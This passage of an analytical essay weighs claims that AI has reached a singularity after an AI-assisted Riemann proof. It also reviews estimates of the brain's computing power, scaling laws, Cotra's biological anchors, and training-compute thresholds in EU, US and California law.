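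In a long post on the same day, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave the argument that Musk had left out. He called the proof a greater intellectual feat than anything people had achieved. He argued that a good score in a mathematics competition in late 2024 had already shown that AI had the raw intelligence for everyday engineering and business, and that the proof showed the same for nearly every major field. Where AI still fell short, he wrote, "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck", and AI instead lacked specialised knowledge and other practical things. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as concluding that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research and to become superhuman at improving themselves. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which Wang places in the future.

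Wang's argument depends on treating intelligence as one quantity, so that whoever can solve the hardest problem can solve the easier ones. Mathematics is unusual because a program such as Lean can check a step in a proof immediately and with little computation, so an AI system can try a vast number of steps and keep the ones that work. Checking takes longer in other fields. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and an AI researcher has to train a model to find out whether an idea was any good. AI might therefore become far better than people at mathematics while remaining ordinary at work where checking is slow.

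Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked the same assumption in his reply to Musk, which NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces. He called what we supposedly have now "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", because we still don't have level-5 driving, meaning a car that drives itself in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Musk has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

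One user answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, which is a fair point about the 20 hours. Another said that the label "level 5" was irrelevant because driverless cars that outperform people were already carrying customers. It is harder to find an answer about robots, and dexterity was on Brooks's list in 2008. So machines still can't do some of the tasks in Hanson's archipelago, and many of those tasks are manual work.

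The force of LeCun's reply depends on the definition of superintelligence. Musk claimed superintelligence without qualification, so if the word means a mind better than people at everything, one clear failure refutes him. Good's definition covers only *intellectual* activities, and it's debatable whether driving is one. The machine in his 1959 version only has to be good at design, so it could be very bad at driving. LeCun's examples are therefore no evidence that an intelligence explosion is far off. They do show that success in mathematics is a poor predictor of success elsewhere, which is a problem for Wang's argument because it depends on mathematics being a good predictor.

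The proof has one great advantage over Altman's capabilities and Musk's breakout as a sign. Mathematicians had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as exceptionally hard long before any AI could solve it, so nobody could choose it afterwards to suit the story. How much weight the proof deserves depends mostly on how likely it was if no singularity was near. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that a singularity is near, and puts the chance of such a proof at 60% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The proof then raises her estimate to 40%, as in the table. But if she thinks AI was likely to become very good at checkable mathematics anyway, and so raises the second figure from 10% to 40%, the same proof raises her estimate only to about 14%.

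A competing proof raises the second figure a little more. On the same day as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that takes a different approach. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, thought it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not ready to submit. If it holds up, one person could prove the hypothesis without AI, though it took him far longer than six weeks.

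Other results followed in November, but they add less than their number suggests. VentureBeat includes a proposed quantum theory of gravity, which a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI developed with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The theory remains unverified and contested. Another result was a step towards defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, which its human author, Nathaniel Craig, called more an answer in principle than in practice. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs, both checked in Lean, that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the informal claims, the same concern Maynard had raised about Lean. All of these results came from a small number of closely related systems within about ten days.

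VentureBeat concluded that the world was not yet in a post-human singularity, because people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and interpreted the results. Some people who expected superintelligence soon did not claim that it was here either. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, had told an NDTV conference in October that it might be a year to eighteen months away. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, responded to the November results by bringing forward a forecast he had held for nearly two decades. That response is more consistent with updating by likelihood ratios than announcing that superintelligence had arrived would have been.

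The Riemann proof followed the division of labour that VentureBeat describes. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. A proof for which no person had chosen the problem or the approach would be stronger evidence of a singularity, at least in Good's sense, because his machine has to design its successor without human direction.

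## Is there an amount of computing that marks human-level machines?

Unlike the singularity announcements that executives made in 2026, an older line of forecasting starts from an amount of computing. Forecasters estimate a brain-equivalent, the number of operations per second that would match the work of one human brain, and then estimate when machines will reach it. Their figures run from about 10¹³ to 10²¹ operations per second, a hundred-million-fold range, so there is no firm number for checking whether a computer has the power to do what a person does.

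### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it better than most of the brain, and engineers had already written programs that do similar work for robots. Moravec (1998) explains his reasoning in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*.

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina gets through about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
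2. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. So matching the whole brain should take about 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The third step is the riskiest, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does about as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec puts the retina at about 100 million neurons and the brain at about 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons would have given 10¹² instructions a second, a hundredth of his answer. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate of 10¹³, which was based on neuron counts. Volume and neuron count give different answers because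 some parts of the brain are much denser than others. The cerebellum, which coordinates movement, has three-quarters of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its volume, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of Ray Kurzweil's latest book. Nobody knows whether volume or neuron count is the better guide to computing, or whether either is a good one.

Moravec's total allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. He concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together and need not copy the workings of each cell.

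*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) checks its estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, in which case the near-even match supported the estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. One third or one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, and the same match would then have supported an estimate of 10¹³ or 10¹⁵ instructions per second.

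### From one estimate to a range

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ and added two of the same kind. A program that located sounds as well as people do needed about 10¹¹ calculations a second, and the brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10⁴ neurons from the cerebellum needed 10⁸ calculations a second, which scales up to 10¹⁵ for 10¹¹ neurons. He adopted 10¹⁶ to be conservative.

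Kurzweil saw the agreement between these results as corroboration, and it does support them somewhat. But all three estimates start from a region that handles the senses or movement and assume that the rest of the brain does similar work. If the regions we use for planning or language work differently, all three are wrong.

He also calculated how much computing it might take to copy a particular person's mind, down to individual connections. With 10¹¹ neurons and 10³ connections each, the brain has 10¹⁴ connections. If each connection can signal every five milliseconds, the brain can produce 2 × 10¹⁶ signals a second, which he rounded to 10¹⁶. At about 10³ calculations per signal, the total is 10¹⁹ calculations a second. He reasonably treated this as an upper bound, since it assumes that every connection is always signalling at its maximum rate.

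Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is a much longer investigation. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts and compared four methods. The "mechanistic" method adds up the computing needed to model the brain's parts closely enough to reproduce what it can do, much as Kurzweil did to reach 10¹⁹. The "functional" method, which Moravec used, scales up from a brain region that programs can already imitate. A third method calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information. The fourth, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly, uses the rate at which signals travel around the brain.

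He finds it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. These are personal degrees of confidence, and he asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures. He trusts the functional method less than the mechanistic one, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some newer deep neural network models of retinal neurons point to numbers above his main range. This is a problem for Moravec's second step, since 100 instructions may be enough to find an edge in a picture but not to do everything a retina does.

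The three authors count different things: Moravec counts instructions, Kurzweil "calculations" and Carlsmith floating-point operations. The reviewer of Kurzweil's book notes that one instruction might take one clock cycle and another six, though a factor of six is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The disagreement is also old. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, which made supercomputers, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a version of his essay for NASA, reports that the participants generally agreed that a mind could exist outside a brain, but argued about the hardware it would need. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected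 that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, in which case computers could fall short by a factor of as much as 10 billion.

The fastest computers of the early 1990s ran at roughly 10¹¹ FLOP/s, so the two minorities put the brain at about 10¹⁴ and 10²¹. Twenty-eight years later, Carlsmith's figures spanned almost the same range. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that difference of a factor of 10⁷ moves a predicted date by about 35 years. Vinge thought there might never be a singularity if the highest estimate was right.

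### Kurzweil's arithmetic for 2045

Kurzweil used the brain-equivalent to predict when the singularity would occur. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument with page references to the 2005 book. At two dates, Kurzweil compares the capacity of the computing hardware produced in a year with that of all human brains.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
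| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Number of $1,000 purchases | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New capacity produced in the year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains (10¹⁰ people at 10¹⁶ each) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New capacity divided by all brains | 1 | 10⁹ |

For the early 2030s he gave a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹, because specialised chips and idle computers on the internet might let $1,000 buy 10²⁰ calculations a second. He did not count this first crossing as a singularity, since it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He expected the second crossing to do so. On the website for *The Singularity Is Near*, he dates it to 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a year will be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

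The multiplication is correct. Ten billion people is a generous round number, and holding yearly spending at a trillion dollars after 2030 is cautious. The top row is harder to reconcile with the rest of the book, where Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy the equivalent of about a thousand brains by 2030. At 10¹⁶ each, that is 10¹⁹, a hundred times the figure in the table, though the specialised chips might account for the difference. The amount of computing $1,000 buys then has to grow a billionfold between the two columns. If that takes thirteen years, it must double about every five months. Kurzweil did expect the doubling time, which he put at a year in 2005, to keep getting shorter.

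One of AI Impacts' objections is that Kurzweil compares a year's production of computers with the whole stock of brains, when he should use the whole stock of computers. This makes little difference if computers last only a few years. A more serious objection is that Kurzweil doesn't explain why the disruption would require a billionfold advantage. If machines matched all human brains combined in the early 2030s, it's hard to see why that wouldn't be disruptive enough. A billionfold advantage might serve as an upper bound, by which something drastic should surely have happened. But Kurzweil's prediction of 2045 depends on choosing that number as the threshold.

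Kurzweil argued that the date of the singularity depends little on the estimate of the brain's capacity. If 10¹⁶ were too low by a factor of a thousand, he wrote, the singularity would come only about eight years later, and a factor of a billion would delay it by about twenty-one years. This is a good reply to the objection that nobody knows the brain's true capacity, but it works only if the price of computing falls as fast as he expected.

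*The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, gives a figure that tests this. After inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when the first book came out some eighteen years earlier. That is a doubling every sixteen months, whereas doubling every year would have given a factor of about 262,000. At the sixteen-month pace, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate means a delay of thirteen years rather than eight, and the billionfold improvement between the columns of the table takes about forty years.

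Kurzweil's recent figures for the price of computing disagree. He told the radio programme Science Friday that a dollar buys 135 billion calculations a second, but in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity, According to Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, he says half a trillion. So $1,000 buys between 1.35 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. In his 2005 book he thought it reasonable to expect 10¹⁶ by around 2020, which was too high by a factor of between 20 and 74. But according to the reader's review, his new book also lowers the estimate for the brain from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴. By the new estimate, $1,000 does buy a brain's worth of computing and the forecast came true at most a few years late, but the same computers fall short by the old one.

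The 2024 book keeps the date of 2045 but changes the threshold. It defines the singularity as the point at which people merge with AI and add "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". This compares one person's added computing power with that person's brain, whereas the 2005 argument compared a year's production of computing power with all of humanity. At 10¹⁴ calculations a second per brain, a million brains' worth is 10²⁰. If a person has $1,000 to spend, and the computing power it buys doubles every sixteen months from its 2023 level, it would buy that much between about 2047 and 2049, close to the book's date. The 2005 argument needed $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, which at the same pace would not happen until the 2070s.

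### The machines that have passed the mark

Computers have passed most of these estimates. In 2008 Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first to reach a petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first in the public rankings to reach an exaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. AI companies now build clusters of 200,000 or more chips. If each chip is comparable to Nvidia's H100, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 200,000 of them have a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. For comparison, the table includes the V100, an older Nvidia chip that Carlsmith priced at about $10,000.

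| Machine | FLOP/s | Brains at 10¹³ each | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ | At 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One V100 chip | 10¹⁴ | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| First petaFLOP/s computer (2008) | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| First exaFLOP/s computer (2022) | 10¹⁸ | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Cluster of 200,000 H100-class chips | 2 × 10²⁰ | 20 million | 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The supercomputer rankings use 64-bit numbers, while the chip figures are for the shorter, less precise numbers that AI programs use. Rated on 64-bit numbers, the cluster would score roughly a fifteenth as much. This doesn't change any conclusion, because neighbouring columns differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

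If the estimate of 10¹³ is right, the largest computers overtook the brain around the turn of the century. If 10¹⁵ is right, they did so in 2008, and if 10²¹ is right, a cluster of 200,000 chips has only a fifth of the brain's computing power. The date when machines surpass the brain therefore depends on which estimate someone chooses, and it could be any time in the past quarter of a century or still in the future.

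By Carlsmith's central estimate, the first petaFLOP/s computer matched the human brain's computing power eighteen years ago, and nothing that Good or Vinge would have called a singularity followed. As evidence of a coming singularity, that computer has a likelihood ratio close to 1, as does the largest data centre ever built, because physicists wanted it for simulations whether or not a singularity was coming.

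The entries in the table also assume that processing speed is the only limit. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy, and he warns that this is often the real bottleneck. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its connections. He didn't have that much, so his program rebuilt the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A cluster calculated to equal 200,000 brains might therefore match far fewer in practice.

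### Is parity necessary, or sufficient?

Kurzweil expressed the usual view of hardware in 2005, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, when he wrote that brain-scale computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level ability because the right software is also needed. He was clearly right that capacity is not sufficient, since Roadrunner reached a petaFLOP/s without gaining human-level ability.

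But Roadrunner is a weak test, for a reason Moravec gave in 1998. The best supercomputers then could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. He expected their owners to keep them for physics, since nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to make one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI research would have to wait until such power became cheap. Roadrunner's failure to become intelligent in 2008 therefore shows that computing power isn't enough by itself, but it is little evidence of what AI researchers would have done with the machine if they'd had it for a few years.

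The large AI clusters are a better test, because companies built them for this purpose. They have produced systems that excel at mathematics and programming. By most of the estimates, a cluster has thousands of times the computing power of a brain, yet, as Yann LeCun pointed out in November, robots still can't do much of what an eight-year-old can. They must lack something other than operations per second.

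The first half of Kurzweil's phrase, that brain-scale computing is necessary, is more doubtful. Proving it would require showing that no program could do the same work with less, and none of the estimates does this. Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith all calculate an amount that would be *enough*, given the right program. Carlsmith says his methods don't directly indicate the minimum, since the most efficient way to perform a task may look nothing like the brain's way. For single tasks the minimum can be very low. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any of us, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov with a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. Nobody knows the minimum for everything a person can do. On this evidence, brain-scale hardware is probably sufficient as far as hardware goes but may not be necessary, which is close to the reverse of the usual verdict.

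Vinge expected hardware to come first because software has had many false starts. That reason still holds despite this objection, because it concerns how engineers work, not how much computing a mind needs. People who don't yet know how to do something need to try wasteful methods and run experiments that fail, and cheap computing lets them. So even if an efficient program could run on much less than a brain-equivalent, the first working program is likely to need more.

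The history of AI gives this argument some support, though events did not go as Kurzweil planned. In 2005 he expected the software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain, citing as evidence that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year. AI Impacts objects that he never turned this into a date to compare with the hardware forecast. Engineers made progress without detailed maps of the brain, by training artificial neural networks, which resemble it only loosely, on very large collections of examples.

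Such networks were an old idea. Kurzweil recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell in 1964 and seeing the Perceptron, a single-layer neural network that could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that more layers would solve the problem, but died in 1971 without testing this. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT had proved that a single-layer network could not solve some simple problems, and most of the funding disappeared. Researchers were using several layers by the 1980s, but networks with many layers needed more computing and more examples than anyone could practically supply. According to Kurzweil, hardware made them practical in the mid-2010s. By 2016 a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing power as it had in 1969.

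The same idea that had failed on the computers of the 1960s worked on much faster ones, which is the best reply to people who dismiss hardware because it isn't sufficient. Moravec had noticed something similar in robotics. Roboticists had long been stuck with 1 MIPS computers, but these began to improve in the early 1990s, and by the middle of the decade robots with 100 MIPS could drive long distances fast. In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Moravec claims that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware.

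Better algorithms and the arrival of very large data sets also helped, as Kurzweil acknowledges. In 1969 nobody could have collected millions of labelled photographs or a large share of the world's writing, however fast their computer was. The history shows that abundant computing helped and that a shortage of it had held one good idea back for decades, but not that anything in particular happens at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Many-layered networks took off several years after the largest computers had passed Carlsmith's figure, and well before $1,000 could buy the 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil originally specified.

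Moravec came closer than Kurzweil to describing how machines would be trained. He predicted in 1998 that big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would learn from large sets of examples, and that manufacturers would then copy the results into any number of cheaper machines. A brain-equivalent describes only the machine that runs the finished program. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. A computer can therefore match the brain's speed long before anyone can afford to train a program that makes good use of it.

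## Does the computing used to train a model show how capable it is?

Training compute should be a better guide to a model's capability than the speed of a machine, because it measures the computation used to train that particular model. It is a good guide when comparing models that one company trained by the same methods, but a poor one across companies and a worse one across years. This is a problem for governments that have written fixed compute thresholds into their rules.

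### What more compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its "loss" measures how badly it does this. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the loss falls smoothly as training compute increases, a relationship they called a scaling law. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) explains that the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 3%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute. A later Google DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after one of its models, found a curve that bends, so lowering the loss takes even more compute than this formula predicts.

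People use a model for its abilities, and the scaling law doesn't predict which of those will change as the loss falls. OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, or roughly 70 times as much at each step. If the law held exactly, each step cut the loss by only about a fifth, yet people who used the models noticed a large difference. A small fall in the loss can evidently go with a large change in what a model can do.

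In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) looked for a link between training compute and a measure closer to useful work, the time horizon used by the research organisation METR. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the system completes half of the time. The study used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers trained several sizes by nearly the same methods. When time horizon was plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, the models in each family fell close to a straight line, and the lines had similar slopes. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too little or too much text for their size.

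This is fairly good evidence that more compute makes models more capable when the methods stay fixed. But it covers only two model families, and the authors inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The lines also flatten somewhat at the top, the part that matters most for forecasting a singularity.

### Musk's tenfold rule

In March 2026 the investment bank Morgan Stanley cited Elon Musk's belief that ten times the compute will double a model's intelligence. *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, paraphrases the claim without naming the interview it came from. It puts only the word "intelligence" in quotation marks, and that word most needs explaining. Musk's exact wording would matter because a rule of thumb for engineers would need to be tested differently from a law of nature.

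The claim, as paraphrased, is that ten times the compute doubles a model's intelligence, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. If intelligence means accuracy at predicting text (one divided by the loss), the exponent is only 0.05. Ten times the compute then makes a model 12% more accurate, and doubling its accuracy takes a million times the compute.

The time horizon leads to a different conclusion. According to Whitfill and colleagues, it doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate, and better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by another 3.5 or so each year. If training took a constant share of that compute, the combined 11.5-fold yearly increase produced a 3.3-fold increase in the horizon. That is an exponent of about 0.49, so ten times the compute, with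 the same algorithms, would roughly triple the horizon. This rough calculation suggests that Musk's rule understates how much capability, measured this way, grows with compute.

Other measures can't keep doubling. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart in which the score on a mathematics exam rose by about the same number of points each time the company multiplied the compute by the same factor. A score of 60% can't double, because the maximum is 100%. Musk's rule is neither true nor false until someone defines a unit of intelligence, and his listeners will probably choose one that suits them.

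Morgan Stanley's researchers said that the scaling laws behind the claim were holding. Lichtenberg also mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPVal, a test of economically valuable tasks, but one model's score can't show what a tenfold increase does. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4.5 is more useful, because OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for the first stage of training GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months, to estimate what this increase should have achieved. It finds GPT-4.5 on the trend or slightly above it, so the increase worked about as well as earlier ones had. OpenAI may still have been disappointed. Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes the company thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a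 smaller model from Anthropic.

### Why the same total buys more each year

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute. They improve the design of the network, choose better text, or balance the size of the model against the amount of training text. Forecasters therefore compare models from different years by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to one of 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 2023 efficiency.

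The same arithmetic shows how quickly a fixed amount of compute goes out of date as a measure of ability. Suppose training a model to some level of ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² |

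A developer could reach that level with under 10²⁵ FLOP after about 25 months at a threefold gain, or about 15 months at a sixfold gain.

Estimates of the real gain vary a good deal. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an uncertainty range of about 1.8 to 5.3. Epoch AI's usual threefold figure is based on this work. The 3.5-fold estimate that Whitfill and colleagues derived from time horizons is reasonably close to that.

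Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got between 16 and 60 in a December 2025 post, which he described as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. He estimated how much less computing later developers needed to match a level that others had already reached, and he included the later stages of training, while Ho and colleagues concentrated on text prediction. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. A figure as high as Scher's may therefore accurately describe how fast the computing needed to match an existing ability falls, but overstate how fast the best models improve.

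Forethought cautions that tripling efficiency has the same effect as tripling compute, which by the scaling law makes a model about 6% more accurate. Each level of accuracy then takes less compute, but reaching the next level still requires the same proportional increase in compute.

### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, is the most elaborate attempt to predict when powerful AI will arrive from the computing needed to train it. "TAI" is transformative AI, which changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing needed to run a mind, but Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train one with 2020 methods, and when somebody would be able and willing to pay for them.

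Cotra's anchors are biological quantities that might be close to the training computation required. One is the computation a brain performs while growing up, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is far larger, because it counts the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry, which she estimated at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The remaining anchors lie mostly between these. Three start from the size of a brain-like network and differ in how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well, and another starts from the amount of information in the human genome. She gave each anchor a weight, with only 5% for childhood and 10% for evolution, and combined them with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to get a median date of about 2050.

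The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Cotra's model can still be partly tested against events. GPT-4 was trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and did not transform the world, which is evidence against the simplest form of the childhood anchor, although Cotra had allowed for machines learning less efficiently than children.

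Her assumption about algorithms has proved less accurate. She assumed that the compute needed for a task would halve every two or three years, so the task would need between 10 and 32 times less compute after a decade. With the newer estimate of a threefold reduction each year, it would need about 59,000 times less. Combining that estimate with her anchors gives a much earlier date, without changing any assumption about brains.

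In 2022, Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040. One reason was that AI might be transformative once it could automate AI research, which requires a narrower set of skills than she had originally considered. In a discussion in late 2023, she estimated that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in about thirteen years, though that is a different milestone. Tom Davidson, then her colleague, built a successor model in 2023. His best guess for the training requirement was about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, and his model included AI speeding up the research that lowers it. In both revisions, the requirement changes over time, and neither gives a fixed FLOP total to watch for.

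### The numbers in law

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to help decide which general-purpose models need extra oversight. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) still gives the same threshold.

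The Act's drafters explained the threshold in Recital 111, where they called training compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and wrote that the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that it is an exception. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the Act also lets regulators use benchmarks and other indicators to classify a model that falls under 10²⁵.

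In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above that threshold, how they protected the resulting models, and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, measured in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

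California still uses this number. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027.

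None of these lawmakers claimed that a model becomes fundamentally different at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Hooker (2024) objects in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that none of the policies justifies its choice of number, and the use of round numbers gives her objection some support.

### How GPT-5 did more with less

Every new GPT model before GPT-5 used far more training compute than the one before it, and each whole-number version typically used about a hundred times as much as the last. If that trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

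OpenAI's division of the work between two stages of training explains this. In pre-training, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In post-training, its makers shape how it uses what it has learned, and much of this is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks its answers, and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods then allowed them to get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

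Suppose a company used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million and $2 million achieve the same result, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model that matched it with a ninth of the compute would need about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below California's threshold. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

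OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks that, under pressure from competitors, it lacked the time, the post-training data and the spare compute for experiments. So the smaller total was partly due to commercial circumstances, and it doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering. OpenAI didn't use less compute overall, either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went on experiments, which a model's training total leaves out.

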